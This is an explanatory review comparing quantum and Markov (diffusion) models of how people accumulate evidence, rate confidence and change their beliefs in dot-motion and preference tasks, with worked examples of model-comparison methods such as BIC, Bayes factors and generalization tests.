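# Quantum and Markov models of how people change their beliefs and when they decide: what the comparisons show

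## The question, the experiments and how models are compared

A person watches a cloud of moving dots on a screen. Most jump about at random, but a few drift together to the left or right, and the person has to judge which. After a second or two, a tone sounds and the person rates how sure they are, from 0 (certain the drift is to the left) to 100 (certain it is to the right). If the rating is 70, what did the person believe just before the tone?

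Psychologists study this question with mathematical models of evidence accumulation, the gradual build-up of support for one answer over another while a person watches or thinks. In a Markov model, the belief was already at a definite point on the scale when the tone sounded. It had moved up and down by chance as the dots moved, and the person read off where it was. In a quantum model, the person's state was spread over many levels of the scale at once (a superposition), with no single position. Each level had some potential to become the answer, and the act of rating produced the 70. A third kind, the open-system model, lets both processes run together.

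Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2020) compare the first two accounts in *Comparison of Markov versus quantum dynamical models of human decision making*. The three psychologists built several of the quantum models in the comparison, so they have a stake in the result, although their review includes tests that went against the quantum models. They point out that the two accounts are hard to tell apart if the person stops thinking after answering, because either model can produce a spread of ratings over many trials. Their predictions differ when people answer, take in more evidence and then answer again.

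### The dot-motion task

Researchers like the dots because they can use them to control exactly how much evidence a person gets. The percentage of dots that move in the same direction is called the dot coherence, which is unrelated to coherence in quantum theory. Some experiments make the drift very easy to see, such as the one in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, which used coherences of up to 51.2%. In *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) used only 2, 4, 8 and 16%, levels at which people remain unsure for some time. Their participants' average first rating in favour of the correct direction was 54 at 2% coherence and 80 at 16%.

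Participants in that experiment watched white dots in a black circle. The computer divided the dots into three groups and showed the groups in turn, at sixty frames a second. Each time a group reappeared, its drifting dots had moved a quarter of a degree of visual angle, which looks like a drift of five degrees a second. Participants gave their ratings with a joystick on a semicircular scale. They earned $10 a session and up to $5 more for good ratings, under a scoring rule that paid most when the rating matched their real chance of being right. Exaggerating their certainty would therefore lose them money, which gives some reason to take the ratings at face value.

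Experimenters collect three measures from tasks of this kind: the choice (left or right), the confidence rating and the response time. Busemeyer, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Quantum—Markov Open System Models to Human Cognition and Decision*, give the example of a radiologist who examines a breast image, takes some time to decide whether it shows a cancer and can then say how sure they are. The measures tend to move together. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, stronger dot motion made people more accurate, faster and more confident. Predicting all three measures with the same settings is a harder test of a model than predicting only choices.

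In some experiments people answer on a signal, as in the opening example. *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks* calls this "interrogation". In others they answer when they are ready ("free response" or "optional stopping"). *Dynamic Excitatory and Inhibitory Gain Modulation Can Produce Flexible, Robust and Optimal Decision-making* describes well-known experiments with monkeys that used both. In one version the monkey moved its eyes left or right when it was ready, and in the other it watched for one second and then waited for a cue before answering. When people answer on a signal, a model only has to predict the state of their support at that moment, but for free response it also needs a rule for stopping. Such a rule fits a Markov model more naturally, because a Markov model always has a current position to compare with a threshold.

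The same mathematics applies to preferences. Busemeyer and his co-authors distinguish weighing evidence about a fact, as a viewer does when wondering which character in a murder mystery is guilty, from weighing how attractive an action is, as a driver does when wondering whether to risk passing a car on a two-lane road. Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021), in *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*, asked people to choose between restaurant gift cards and between monetary gambles. These pairs generally had no objectively better option, so the researchers could not score ratings as right or wrong. Instead, they measured preference strength as the rating's distance from the midpoint of the scale. A result about gift cards therefore does not automatically apply to beliefs about dots, even if the same equation describes both.

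### What "quantum" means here

Quantum and Markov models use different rules of probability. A Markov model gives each level of the scale an ordinary probability. A quantum model gives each level an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is the probability of reporting that level. Amplitudes can cancel one another, which probabilities cannot do, so the two models sometimes predict different answers from people. Quantum models do not require the brain to be a quantum computer, and Busemeyer and colleagues state that they do not propose this. In his lecture slides, *A quantum-markov open systems model of Preference accumulation*, Busemeyer also says that the subject is not a theory of consciousness and describes it as "a mathematical theory about human behavior".

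How a brain might follow the quantum rules is an open question. Busemeyer and colleagues doubt that physical superpositions would survive in tissue as noisy as the brain. They think it more likely that an ordinary network of neurons produces behaviour that quantum mathematics happens to describe well, and researchers have proposed a few such networks. They also grant that a firm link to neurons would make their case more convincing. Markov models already have such links, which is an advantage, but it does not show which model predicts behaviour better.

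The deeper disagreement is about the source of uncertainty. In a Markov model, a person's belief already has a definite position, and the probabilities describe what an outside observer doesn't know about it. Philosophers and physicists call this epistemic uncertainty. A researcher who knew everything about the person's state just before the tone could predict the rating, apart from any slip of the hand. In a quantum model, even that researcher could give only probabilities, because the belief has no definite position at that point. This uncertainty is part of the person's own state and is called ontic uncertainty.

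Ontic uncertainty means that the person's state does not yet settle which rating they will give. This differs from being unsure about the dots, since a person in a Markov model can be very unsure about them and still have a definite belief, at or near 50. Kvam and colleagues also separate ontic uncertainty from aleatory uncertainty, the textbook term for chance in the world, as in the throw of a die. They argue that in a classical system, better measurements or a more detailed description can make both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty as small as one likes, but ontic uncertainty would remain. Answering reduces it, because the person has to settle on something in order to respond. If that is correct, asking a question changes the person's state and can alter what they say later, and an experimenter can look for the change.

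### How researchers score the models

Both kinds of model predict how often each answer should occur, so comparing them requires measuring how far their predictions are from the data. In an invented example that illustrates the usual methods, a person watches the dots for two seconds on each of ten trials and picks the correct direction seven times. In one model, the person is guessing, so the chance of being correct is 0.5 on every trial. In the other, the person has some skill, and the chance of being correct is a parameter, a number that the researcher adjusts to fit the data. The best-fitting value here is 0.7.

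The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the answers that actually occurred. For guessing this is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.00098. For skill it is 0.7 to the seventh power times 0.3 to the third, or about 0.0022. Likelihoods become tiny as trials add up, so researchers take the natural logarithm and multiply it by minus two:

G² = −2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower G² is better. It is 13.9 for the guessing model and 12.2 for the skill model. The absolute size of G² tells us little because it grows with the number of trials, so we compare models by the difference between their G² values on the same data.

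The skill model could not have lost this contest, because 0.5 is one of the values open to it. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a charge for each parameter, equal to the natural logarithm of the number of observations:

BIC = G² + (number of parameters) × ln(number of observations)

With ten trials, the penalty is 2.3. This raises the skill model's score to 14.5, so the guessing model is preferred for its lower score of 13.9. If the person instead gets 70 right out of 100, the G² values are 138.6 for guessing and 122.2 for skill. The penalty is now 4.6, which raises the skill model's score to 126.8, still well below the guessing model's.

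A Bayes factor deals with the same problem by averaging the skill model's likelihood over all the values its parameter might have had, weighted by how plausible each one seemed beforehand. The Bayes factor is the ratio of this average to the corresponding figure for the other model. A model that could have accommodated almost any result spreads its probability over many results, which lowers its average likelihood for the one observed. The weakness of this method is that the answer can depend on the weights chosen beforehand. After seven correct answers out of ten, guessing is favoured by 1.3 to 1 if every probability of a correct answer from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible. If the researcher ruled out values below 0.5, because people should not do worse than chance, skill is favoured by 1.4 to 1. With 70 correct out of 100, skill is favoured by more than 400 to 1 under either assumption,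 so the choice of weights hardly matters.

BIC has a different weakness. It counts a model's parameters but doesn't measure how flexible they make the model, and two models with equally many parameters can differ a good deal in how many patterns they can fit. The basic Markov and quantum models that Busemeyer and colleagues fitted to the dot ratings have two parameters each, so BIC penalizes them equally, and a better fit could still come from greater flexibility.

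Suppose the same person also works with shorter and longer displays, and is correct 60% of the time after one second, 70% after two and 72% after three. A parabola, which has three parameters, passes exactly through all three points. A second model has two parameters and assumes that accuracy climbs from chance and then levels off. It misses each point by less than two percentage points. For a five-second display, the parabola turns downwards and predicts 52%, while the second model predicts 77%. If the person then scores 76%, the parabola has predicted badly despite its perfect fit. It was flexible enough to match any results from the first three conditions, and nothing in it reflected how people gain from watching longer.

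More trials in the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. With 10,000 trials at each viewing time and the same percentages, the parabola fits better by about 23 points of G², while the BIC penalty for its extra parameter is only about 10, so BIC would strongly favor the wrong model.

The remedy is the generalization test, which Busemeyer and Wang (2000) formalized in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. The researcher fits each model to data from some conditions, then uses the same parameter values to predict results in a condition not used in the fitting. The model with the smallest prediction error is preferred. Extra parameters give no automatic advantage because the researcher doesn't adjust them to fit the new condition. Cross-validation, a more familiar method, also holds back some data, but from the same conditions.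 In a large sample, the held-back data are nearly identical to the data used for fitting, so a model that is too flexible still predicts them well.

Busemeyer and Wang show that a model can fit existing data much better than a rival and still predict new conditions far worse. They simulated choices between risky actions from a known model, using 17 payoff conditions for fitting and 12 with larger payoffs for testing. One candidate model had six parameters but lacked a key principle, that people discriminate less well between two options when the difference in payoff varies a lot. Another included the principle but had only two parameters and a mistaken assumption about how people value money. In the fitted conditions, the six-parameter model did much better, scoring 45 against 177 on the AIC, a relative of BIC that adds a penalty of two points per parameter. In the new conditions it did far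 worse, with a G², measured against the true model, of 74,216, compared with 272 for the two-parameter model and 6,420 for a crude one-parameter model.

The test requires that the fitted data determine the parameters precisely, that the models make different predictions for the new condition, and that the parameters stay the same across conditions. The last requirement is an assumption about people. If participants pay less attention on long trials, a model could fail even if its account of belief is correct.

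Some predictions can be tested without fitting a model. Standard Markov models predict that asking an earlier question does not by itself change the overall distribution of later ratings, whatever the parameter values. A clear violation is evidence against all such models, so this kind of test is more decisive than a difference of a few points in G².

Even careful scoring can fail to separate competing models. Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026), in *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, recorded choices, confidence and response times in a dot-motion task to test whether one process or two produced the choice and the later confidence rating. All the models they compared belonged to the classical diffusion family, and the behavioural data did not distinguish between one process and two. Electrical recordings from the scalp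 favoured a single process, though this part of the comparison was qualitative, according to the journal's assessment. Quantum and Markov models differ more deeply than those models did, but comparisons between them have so far used only behavioural data.

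## The case for Markov models: a belief is always at a definite point

In a Markov model, a person who answers a question reports a level of support they had already reached. Busemeyer and colleagues call this the read-out assumption. It applies to confidence ratings, choices, preference ratings and the price a person would pay for a gamble. Economists assume something similar when they infer people's preferences from their choices.

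In a Markov model, support follows a single path from level to level on any one trial. Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend (2006), in *Quantum dynamics of human decision-making*, trace this "single path" assumption to classical physics, where Markov processes described gases and diffusion described Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Such a particle always has a definite position, even when nobody observes it. Support may take different paths on two trials with the same dots, so the same person can give different ratings.

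### Levels, rates and the transition matrix

Busemeyer and colleagues divided their dot-motion rating scale, which runs from left to right, into 99 levels of support. The probability that the person is at level j after t seconds is φⱼ(t), and the 99 probabilities always add up to one. At the start of a trial, these probabilities form a narrow hump around the middle, with a standard deviation of five levels.

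The person can move only one level at a time. Steps down occur at a rate α and steps up at a rate β. If α is 100 per second and β is 150 per second, the chance of a step down in a thousandth of a second is about 0.10 and the chance of a step up is about 0.15. Otherwise the person stays at the same level.

The intensity matrix K is a table of these rates. With only three levels, it looks like this:

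| | from level 1 | from level 2 | from level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to level 1 | −β | α | 0 |
| to level 2 | β | −(α + β) | α |
| to level 3 | 0 | β | −α |

The negative entries are the rates at which probability leaves a level. Each column adds up to zero, because whatever leaves one level must arrive at another. The Kolmogorov forward equation uses K to give the change in the whole distribution at each moment:

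dφ/dt = Kφ

For a level away from the ends of the scale, probability flows in from the level below at rate β and from the level above at rate α, and flows out at rate α + β.

To get from momentary changes to a prediction for, say, half a second, we can cut the time t into n short pieces. Over each piece, the distribution changes by a factor of I + (t/n)K, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything as it was. As the pieces get shorter, the product of all these factors approaches the matrix exponential:

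T(t) = exp(tK), so that φ(t) = T(t)φ(0)

The entry in row i and column j of the transition matrix T(t) is the probability that a person now at level j will be at level i after t seconds. With the rates above, someone who starts at 50 will be at 60 on average after a fifth of a second, with a standard deviation of about seven levels. To predict how often people give a certain rating, the researcher adds up the probabilities of the levels that correspond to it.

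Busemeyer and colleagues fitted two numbers for each person at each level of dot coherence. The first was the total rate α + β, which they call the diffusion rate. The second was α's share of that total, which sets the drift. Support tends to rise when this share is below a half.

### From small steps to the diffusion model

Steps of one level are a convenience, and nothing in the theory depends on their size. In the example, support rises by 50 levels a second on average, and its variance grows by 250 a second. If we halve the size of the steps, we can keep both figures the same by raising the rates to 450 down and 550 up. There are now four times as many steps, and they are more evenly balanced, with 55% going up instead of 60%. If we keep shrinking the steps in this way, the path becomes a continuous jitter around a steady trend:

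dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the person's position, v is the drift, and s dW is random noise with a variance of s² per second. This is the diffusion model, also called the drift diffusion model, the standard account of quick decisions between two options. Busemeyer and colleagues used 99 levels because a Markov model with that many comes very close to the diffusion model, so a test of their model is also approximately a test of a diffusion model.

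### How boundaries produce a choice and a response time

When people answer in their own time, the usual stopping rule sets two boundaries, one for each option, with the starting point between them. The first boundary that support reaches determines the choice, and the time taken to reach it is the decision time. In the version with discrete levels, the modeller makes the two boundary levels absorbing by setting all rates out of them to zero, so a path that arrives there never leaves. The probability collected at the upper boundary by time t is the chance that the person has already chosen "right", and the rate at which it grows gives the distribution of decision times for that choice.

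If the boundaries lie one unit above and below the starting point, the drift is one unit a second and s is 1, the person chooses correctly 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. If they move each boundary to half a unit away to decide faster, accuracy drops to 73% and the average time to 0.23 seconds. Changing only the boundaries therefore accounts for the familiar trade-off between speed and accuracy.

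A measured response time also includes the time it takes to see the stimulus and press the button, which modellers add as non-decision time. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) explain in *Diffusion Decision Model* that this has practical uses, such as showing why older adults respond more slowly than younger ones. In many tasks, the fitted models show that older adults wait for more evidence before answering and have longer non-decision times. Their drift, which reflects the quality of the evidence they take in, is no lower than that of younger adults.

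If the starting point was midway between the boundaries, the early models predicted exactly the same distribution of response times for correct answers and errors, which experimenters never find. When decisions are hard and people are careful, errors are slower than correct answers. In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff solved this problem by letting the drift vary at random from trial to trial, an assumption known as drift variability.

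For example, suppose the boundaries are still one unit away, and the drift is 2 on half the trials and 0.5 on the other half. On the high-drift trials, the person takes 0.48 seconds on average and is wrong 2% of the time. On the low-drift trials, they take 0.92 seconds on average and are wrong 27% of the time. Within each set, errors are exactly as fast as correct answers. But nearly all the errors come from the low-drift trials, so over the whole experiment errors take 0.90 seconds on average and correct answers take 0.67. Random variation in the starting point instead makes errors faster than correct answers, a pattern that is common when people hurry through easy decisions.

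Some researchers object that a model with this much freedom could fit anything. Ratcliff and colleagues reply that the objection applies only to models without moment-to-moment noise. They also cite some independent evidence for drift variability, from an experiment in which people distinguished faces from cars. Researchers sorted the trials by whether electrical recordings from the scalp showed a more face-like or a more car-like response, and the fitted drifts differed clearly between the two groups of trials. Drift variability also greatly improved the Markov model's predictions of confidence ratings.

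### Why a question should leave later answers unchanged on average

The read-out assumption explains why Markov models predict that an earlier question has no effect on the overall distribution of later answers. In a simple example with two belief levels, a person starts at level 1 and has a 0.25 chance of switching levels during each interval. How likely are they to be at level 2 after two intervals?

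If nobody asks the person anything at the midpoint, they can end in the other state in two ways. They can stay and then switch (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875) or switch and then stay (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875). The total probability is 0.375.

Suppose an experimenter asks for the person's level at the midpoint. On 75% of trials the person reports level 1, and a quarter of these trials end at level 2. On the other 25% the person reports level 2, and three quarters of these end there. Across all trials, regardless of the midpoint answer, the share ending at level 2 is again 0.1875 + 0.1875 = 0.375.

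The same reasoning works for any number of levels. To get from level j to level i, a person must be at exactly one level k at the midpoint, so we can add up the probabilities of all the routes:

Tᵢⱼ(s + t) = Σₖ Tᵢₖ(s) Tₖⱼ(t)

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. It relies on the person having a definite position at the midpoint, whether or not anyone knows what it is.

To add the question, let Mₐ be a matrix that keeps the probabilities of the levels matching answer a and sets all the others to zero. If the person gives answer a at time t₁, their distribution at the later time t₂, weighted by the chance of that answer, is

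T(t₂ − t₁) Mₐ T(t₁) φ(0)

To ignore the first answer, we add this up over all possible answers. Every level belongs to exactly one answer, so the matrices Mₐ add up to the identity matrix, which leaves T(t₂ − t₁)T(t₁)φ(0). This is also the prediction for people who were never asked for a first answer.

This result is about averages. An individual's first answer is still a strong predictor of the second. In the two-level example, people who report level 2 at the midpoint have a 0.75 chance of being at level 2 at the end, compared with 0.25 for the others. Hearing the first answer reduces the researcher's uncertainty without changing the person's position.

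The derivation also assumes that the question does not alter how support moves afterwards. The rates may change between the two intervals, for instance if the person tires, as long as they change in the same way whether or not anyone asks. Busemeyer and colleagues note that the prediction still holds if evidence decays or if parameters vary from trial to trial. Variation in drift does not affect the prediction because it holds for each drift value, and therefore for any mixture of them.

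If answering changed how the belief moved afterward, the prediction would fail even though the person always had a definite belief. Suppose giving an answer made people more attached to it, so that their chance of switching fell to 0.10. The share at level 2 would then be 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90, or 0.30, instead of 0.375. If experimenters found such a difference, a defender of definite beliefs could still argue that answering affects how the belief moves next, as classical explanations of interference do.

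### The record of diffusion models

The best argument for the Markov view is its long record of explaining choices and response times. In a review, *The Drift Diffusion Model*, Krajbich (2026) concludes that the model accurately accounts for both in perception, memory and preference. In *The Tweedledum and Tweedledee of dynamic decisions*, even Kvam (2024), who has co-written several of the quantum papers, describes evidence accumulation models as "the gold standard" for choices between two options.

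The fits are impressive because the model could easily have been wrong. It can only produce response times that bunch together at the fast end and trail off at the slow end, which is the shape experimenters usually find. In one dot-motion experiment that Ratcliff and colleagues present, the model matched both accuracy and the full range of response times as the task became harder. It failed when people identified letters through flickering visual noise. The noise delayed the whole distribution of response times, and changes in drift alone could not reproduce this, so researchers had to add a delay for forming a stable image of the letter.

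This record supports a definite belief less than it might seem to, because most of it comes from tasks in which people answer only once. Such tasks can't show whether answering changes a belief, because nobody measures the belief again. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025), which Busemeyer co-wrote, lists a single decision followed by a single response as a core assumption of the standard models. These models are also built for decisions that take under a second or two, while participants in the confidence-rating experiment watched the dots for up to two and a half seconds.

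Good fits also don't establish which classical process produces people's decisions. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, removed the moment-to-moment noise. In their model, support for each option grows at a constant rate during a trial, and the person chooses the first option to reach a threshold. Varying only the starting points and growth rates between trials was enough to account for the main patterns in five earlier experiments. The person still has a definite amount of support for each option at every moment, so the view that a belief is always at a definite point does not depend on the details of the diffusion model.

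Some classical models predict more than a single response. In *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024) let evidence keep accumulating after the choice and base confidence on the resulting total. A simple version of this model has trouble explaining experiments in which people become more confident in their errors as the stimulus gets clearer. In an earlier comparison, the same researchers fit choices, response times and confidence better by adding a second running total, which tracks how visible the stimulus is. Modeling confidence may therefore require more than one number, but each number still has a definite value at every moment.

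### Optimal decisions and the brain

People might also have a good reason to decide in this way. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald introduced a procedure for choosing between two hypotheses from noisy data. The person deciding keeps a running total of how strongly each observation favours one hypothesis over the other, and stops when the total reaches a set limit. For a given level of accuracy, this needs the fewest observations on average. Suppose each glimpse of the dots points in the true direction 60% of the time. Someone who starts with no preference and wants to be at least 90% sure should stop when one direction is six glimpses ahead. The running total is a random walk between two boundaries, and its position at any moment corresponds to the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to each direction.

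Ratcliff and colleagues point out that Wald's guarantee requires the person to know how reliable the evidence is. If easy and hard trials are mixed at random, as they were in the confidence-rating experiment, a single pair of boundaries is no longer optimal in Wald's sense. The optimality argument gives us a reason to expect something like a diffusion process in the brain, but we still need to test whether one is there.

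Recordings from monkeys provide more direct support. The neuroscientist Michael Shadlen measured the activity of neurons involved in eye movements while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Activity rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and it reached the same level just before each decision, as expected if evidence accumulates up to a boundary. According to Krajbich, researchers still disagree about whether single neurons accumulate the evidence or it builds up only in the combined activity of many.

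The simplest diffusion model may not describe those neurons correctly. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* reduces more realistic models of the brain to a nonlinear diffusion equation in one dimension. In *The neural implausibility of the diffusion decision model doesn't matter*, Wang and Donkin (2024) defend the standard model as a tool for measuring people's abilities, though they prefer the related Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, in which the drift depends on the current position. Both alternatives change how support moves from moment to moment but keep it at a definite point.

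## The case for closed-system quantum models: an answer creates the belief it reports

Psychologists had reasons to doubt the read-out assumption long before quantum models of belief existed. Busemeyer and colleagues cite decades of research on judgment and behavioural economics suggesting that people often have no existing preference to report and construct one when asked. For example, someone who has never compared two restaurants has to work out an answer on the spot.

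Psychologists usually explain this in one of two ways. People may choose one of several strategies, such as comparing only the prices, or their preference may shift as they take in more information. Neither explanation needs quantum probability, since a person could form a definite preference just before speaking and then report it. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that a quantum model may capture the idea better, because in it the answer itself turns an indefinite state into a definite one. Unlike the older theory, the model also has equations that predict how an answer will change what the person says later.

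Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues, in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, say that this idea is easier to accept in psychology than in physics. It is often reasonable to assume that making a decision changes a person's state of mind, but it is hard to imagine an electron with no position until someone measures it.

### Amplitudes and how they move

The quantum model of the dot-motion ratings has the same 99 levels as the Markov model. Each level j has an amplitude ψⱼ(t), which we can picture as an arrow on a flat page. The squared lengths of the 99 arrows are the probabilities of the possible reports, so they add up to one. The amplitudes start in a narrow hump like the Markov model's.

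A matrix called the Hamiltonian, H, controls how the amplitudes change. With only three levels, it looks like this:

| | from level 1 | from level 2 | from level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to level 1 | μ/3 | σ | 0 |
| to level 2 | σ | 2μ/3 | σ |
| to level 3 | 0 | σ | μ |

Mathematicians call such a matrix tridiagonal, because all its entries are zero except those on the diagonal and right beside it. The diffusion parameter σ sets how fast amplitude passes between neighbouring levels. The drift parameter μ sets how steeply the diagonal entries rise from the bottom of the scale to the top. The Schrödinger equation then gives the change at each moment:

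dψ/dt = −iHψ

Apart from −i, where i is the square root of minus one, this has the same form as the Kolmogorov equation of the Markov model. The solution also looks familiar:

U(t) = exp(−itH), so that ψ(t) = U(t)ψ(0)

The factor −i and the symmetry of H keep the sum of the squared lengths equal to one. A Markov model produces upward drift by making upward steps more frequent than downward ones. The quantum model cannot do this, because the symmetry of H also makes amplitude pass between neighbouring levels at the same rate in both directions. Instead, the diagonal entries of H are larger at higher levels, which makes the arrows there turn faster. Neighbouring arrows come to point in different directions, and this pushes the wave up the scale.

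Busemeyer and colleagues, who built the first model of this kind in 2006, compare the effect to a constant force in mechanics. If σ is 35 and μ is 300, the centre of the wave moves from 50 to about 56 after a quarter of a second, 72 after half a second and 88 after three quarters. The wave speeds up, whereas average support in the Markov model rises at a steady rate until it nears the end of the scale.

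Psychologists call this process a quantum walk, by analogy with the random walk. It is a closed system, meaning that no outside noise disturbs the state and the dots affect it only through H. If two trials have the same settings, the wave takes the same course on both. All the randomness comes from the act of answering, whereas in a Markov model it comes from the path.

Suppose the person watches until time t₁ and then chooses "right". The model sets the amplitudes of all levels that favour "left" to zero and scales up the others until their squares again add up to one. This step is called collapse. The person is now committed to the right-hand half of the scale but still has no single level of confidence within it. If Mₐ is the matrix that keeps only the levels matching answer a, the probability of giving answer a at t₁ and answer b at t₂ is

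‖M_b U(t₂ − t₁) Mₐ U(t₁) ψ(0)‖²

where the double bars and the square mean that we add up the squared lengths of the remaining arrows. The Markov formula has T in place of U and adds up plain probabilities.

### How an answer changes later ones

The Markov example with two belief levels has a quantum counterpart. The person again starts at level 1, there is no drift, and σ multiplied by the length of one interval is 30 degrees. The amplitude for staying at the same level during an interval is cos 30°, or 0.866, and the amplitude for switching is −i sin 30°, or −0.5i. Squaring their lengths gives a 0.75 chance of staying and a 0.25 chance of switching, the same as in the Markov example.

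If an experimenter asks for the person's level after one interval, the state collapses to level 1 or level 2 and the next interval starts from that level. The chance of being at level 2 at the end is then 0.375, as in the Markov model.

If nobody asks, the amplitudes of the two routes to level 2 add up before we square anything:

- stay, then switch: 0.866 × (−0.5i) = −0.433i
- switch, then stay: (−0.5i) × 0.866 = −0.433i

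The sum is −0.866i, and its squared length is 0.75. Asking the question at the midpoint halves the person's chance of ending at level 2.

The difference comes from a cross term. For any two amplitudes a and b,

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos ω

where ω is the angle between the two arrows. Here each route on its own has a probability of 0.1875. The arrows point the same way, so the cross term is 2 × 0.433 × 0.433 = 0.375, which doubles the total. The two routes back to level 1 have amplitudes of 0.75 (staying twice) and −0.25 (switching twice). These point in opposite directions and partly cancel, which lowers the probability from 0.625 to 0.25. A question at the midpoint removes both cross terms, because the person then takes one route or the other. The resulting change in later answers, averaged over the first answers, is called an interference effect.

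Because of interference, the quantum model can also represent being torn differently from being indifferent. Busemeyer and colleagues imagine a radar operator with a tip from an informant who may be lying. In their simulation, an operator who starts out strongly biased against an attack has a 0.16 chance of later reporting one with high confidence, and an operator with the opposite bias has a 0.18 chance. In a Markov model, an operator who is equally likely to start with either bias would have a 0.17 chance. In the quantum model, an operator in a superposition of both biases has a 0.13 chance, lower than with either bias alone.

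Many other quantum models of judgment fit the angle ω to the data. In one well-known experiment, 54% of people chose a holiday in Hawaii if they knew they had passed an exam and 57% if they knew they had failed, but only 32% did if they didn't know the result. Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, calculate that an angle of 114 degrees reproduces the drop, but they warn that fitting a parameter describes a result without necessarily explaining it. This criticism applies less to the quantum walk, because its angles follow from H and the time between answers. A researcher who has estimated μ and σ therefore cannot adjust the interference separately.

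### Why the person must keep thinking

An answer interferes with a later one only if the person keeps weighing evidence in between, which researchers call second-stage processing. If the rating follows the choice immediately, removing the left-hand levels and then picking out level 70 gives the same probability as picking out level 70 directly, so the choice doesn't affect the distribution of ratings. If there is a delay but no choice, amplitude from the two halves of the scale mixes and adds up or cancels. A choice before the delay separates the two halves, so their contributions can combine only as probabilities.

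The quantum model predicts no interference if a participant stops attending after the choice, which makes the prediction harder to refute. A missing effect counts against the model only if the person clearly went on processing. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore checked whether ratings in their two-rating experiment kept moving towards the correct direction after the first answer. The size of the effect should also depend on how unsure the person is. If the dots are easy to judge, nearly all the amplitude is already on the correct side, so the choice removes very little.

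The prediction for immediate ratings also depends on the assumption that people draw the choice and the rating from the same scale. In their 2006 paper, Busemeyer and colleagues accept that this may be wrong, and that the model would need a different representation if the order of the two answers mattered even without a delay. *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* calls the assumption somewhat artificial, because choosing between two options and rating on a continuous scale are different kinds of task.

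### A wave that never settles

If we let the two-level example run on without any questions, the two models soon diverge:

| Intervals | Chance of being at level 2, Markov | Chance of being at level 2, quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The Markov chance approaches 0.5 and stays there, because random switching gradually removes the effect of where the person started. The quantum chance returns to zero after six intervals and then repeats the cycle forever. The wave does not decay in a closed system, and running U backwards would always recover the starting state. But if the person answered after every interval, the quantum chances would exactly match those in the Markov column.

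Busemeyer and colleagues compare the Markov distribution over many levels to sand that the wind blows against a wall, where it piles up and stays. The quantum distribution is more like a wave of water. It reaches the end of the scale, bounces back and then moves forward again. The quantum model therefore predicts that average confidence or preference will rise and fall as people deliberate, and Kvam and colleagues report such swings in preferences.

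The wave model also has no obvious point at which a person decides, because the wave has no current level to compare with a boundary. The modeller has to add an assumption, for instance that people check at short intervals whether they have made up their minds, and each check is a measurement that changes the state.

### Could a definite belief look quantum?

Blutner and beim Graben explain how a belief could have a definite state and yet follow quantum rules, only because questions reveal so little of that state. They aim to give quantum models a firmer foundation, but their argument also weakens the claim that no definite belief exists before a person answers.

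They use the example of a firefly in a box with two translucent windows. The front window shows whether the light is on the left or the right, and the side window shows whether it is near the front or the back. Nobody can look through both windows at once. The firefly is always in one quarter of the box, but an observer can't tell which from a single look.

In ordinary logic, "left, and either front or back" means the same as "left and front, or left and back". An observer at the front window can test the first statement, since it only requires the firefly's light to be on the left. But neither "left and front" nor "left and back" is testable, because each would require both windows. If we count only testable statements, the two are no longer equivalent. Blutner and beim Graben show that the testable statements then combine as they do in quantum theory and can be represented by directions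 in space, although the firefly is an ordinary object. Recordings from scalp electrodes and brain scans are coarse in a similar way, because they lump together many different states of the neurons.

The result depends on timing. Suppose the firefly flies in a circle and flashes twice per lap. Through the front window, the flashes always alternate between left and right, so they don't reveal whether they come from the front or the back. If it flashes four times per lap, an observer who knows its path can work out which quarter it is in from the order of the flashes, and ordinary probability applies again. Blutner and beim Graben also note that a classical system behaves this way only when we describe it by a spread of possible states, which reflects our ignorance, whereas a true quantum system does so even when its state is fully described.

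A more important difference for experiments on belief is that looking through a window does not disturb the firefly. An observer who looks once and ignores the result should expect the same later flashes as someone who never looked. Coarse observation therefore cannot produce an interference effect unless the question also disturbs the belief.

Supporters of quantum models can accept much of this argument, because their theory is about behaviour, and Pothos and colleagues assume a fully classical brain. Coarse observation would then help explain why the quantum rules work. But accepting the argument weakens the idea of ontic uncertainty. If the neurons are in a definite state, a researcher who knew that state completely might be able to predict the answer, even though no single level between 0 and 100 describes the state.

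### Networks that could carry it out

Psychologists can calculate a quantum walk on a standard computer. The state of a 99-level walk is described by 198 ordinary numbers, two for each amplitude. It is less clear how neurons would do the calculation. In *Realistic neurons can compute the operations needed by quantum probability theory*, Stewart and Eliasmith (2013) point out that quantum models represent a mental state as a list of numbers and transform it by algebraic operations. Other theories of cognition use the same operations, and researchers already have biologically realistic neural models that perform them. Stewart and Eliasmith argue that these neural models could be adapted to quantum models. Busemeyer, Fakhari and Kvam proposed a classical network for this purpose in 2017, and Khrennikov and colleagues proposed another in 2018.

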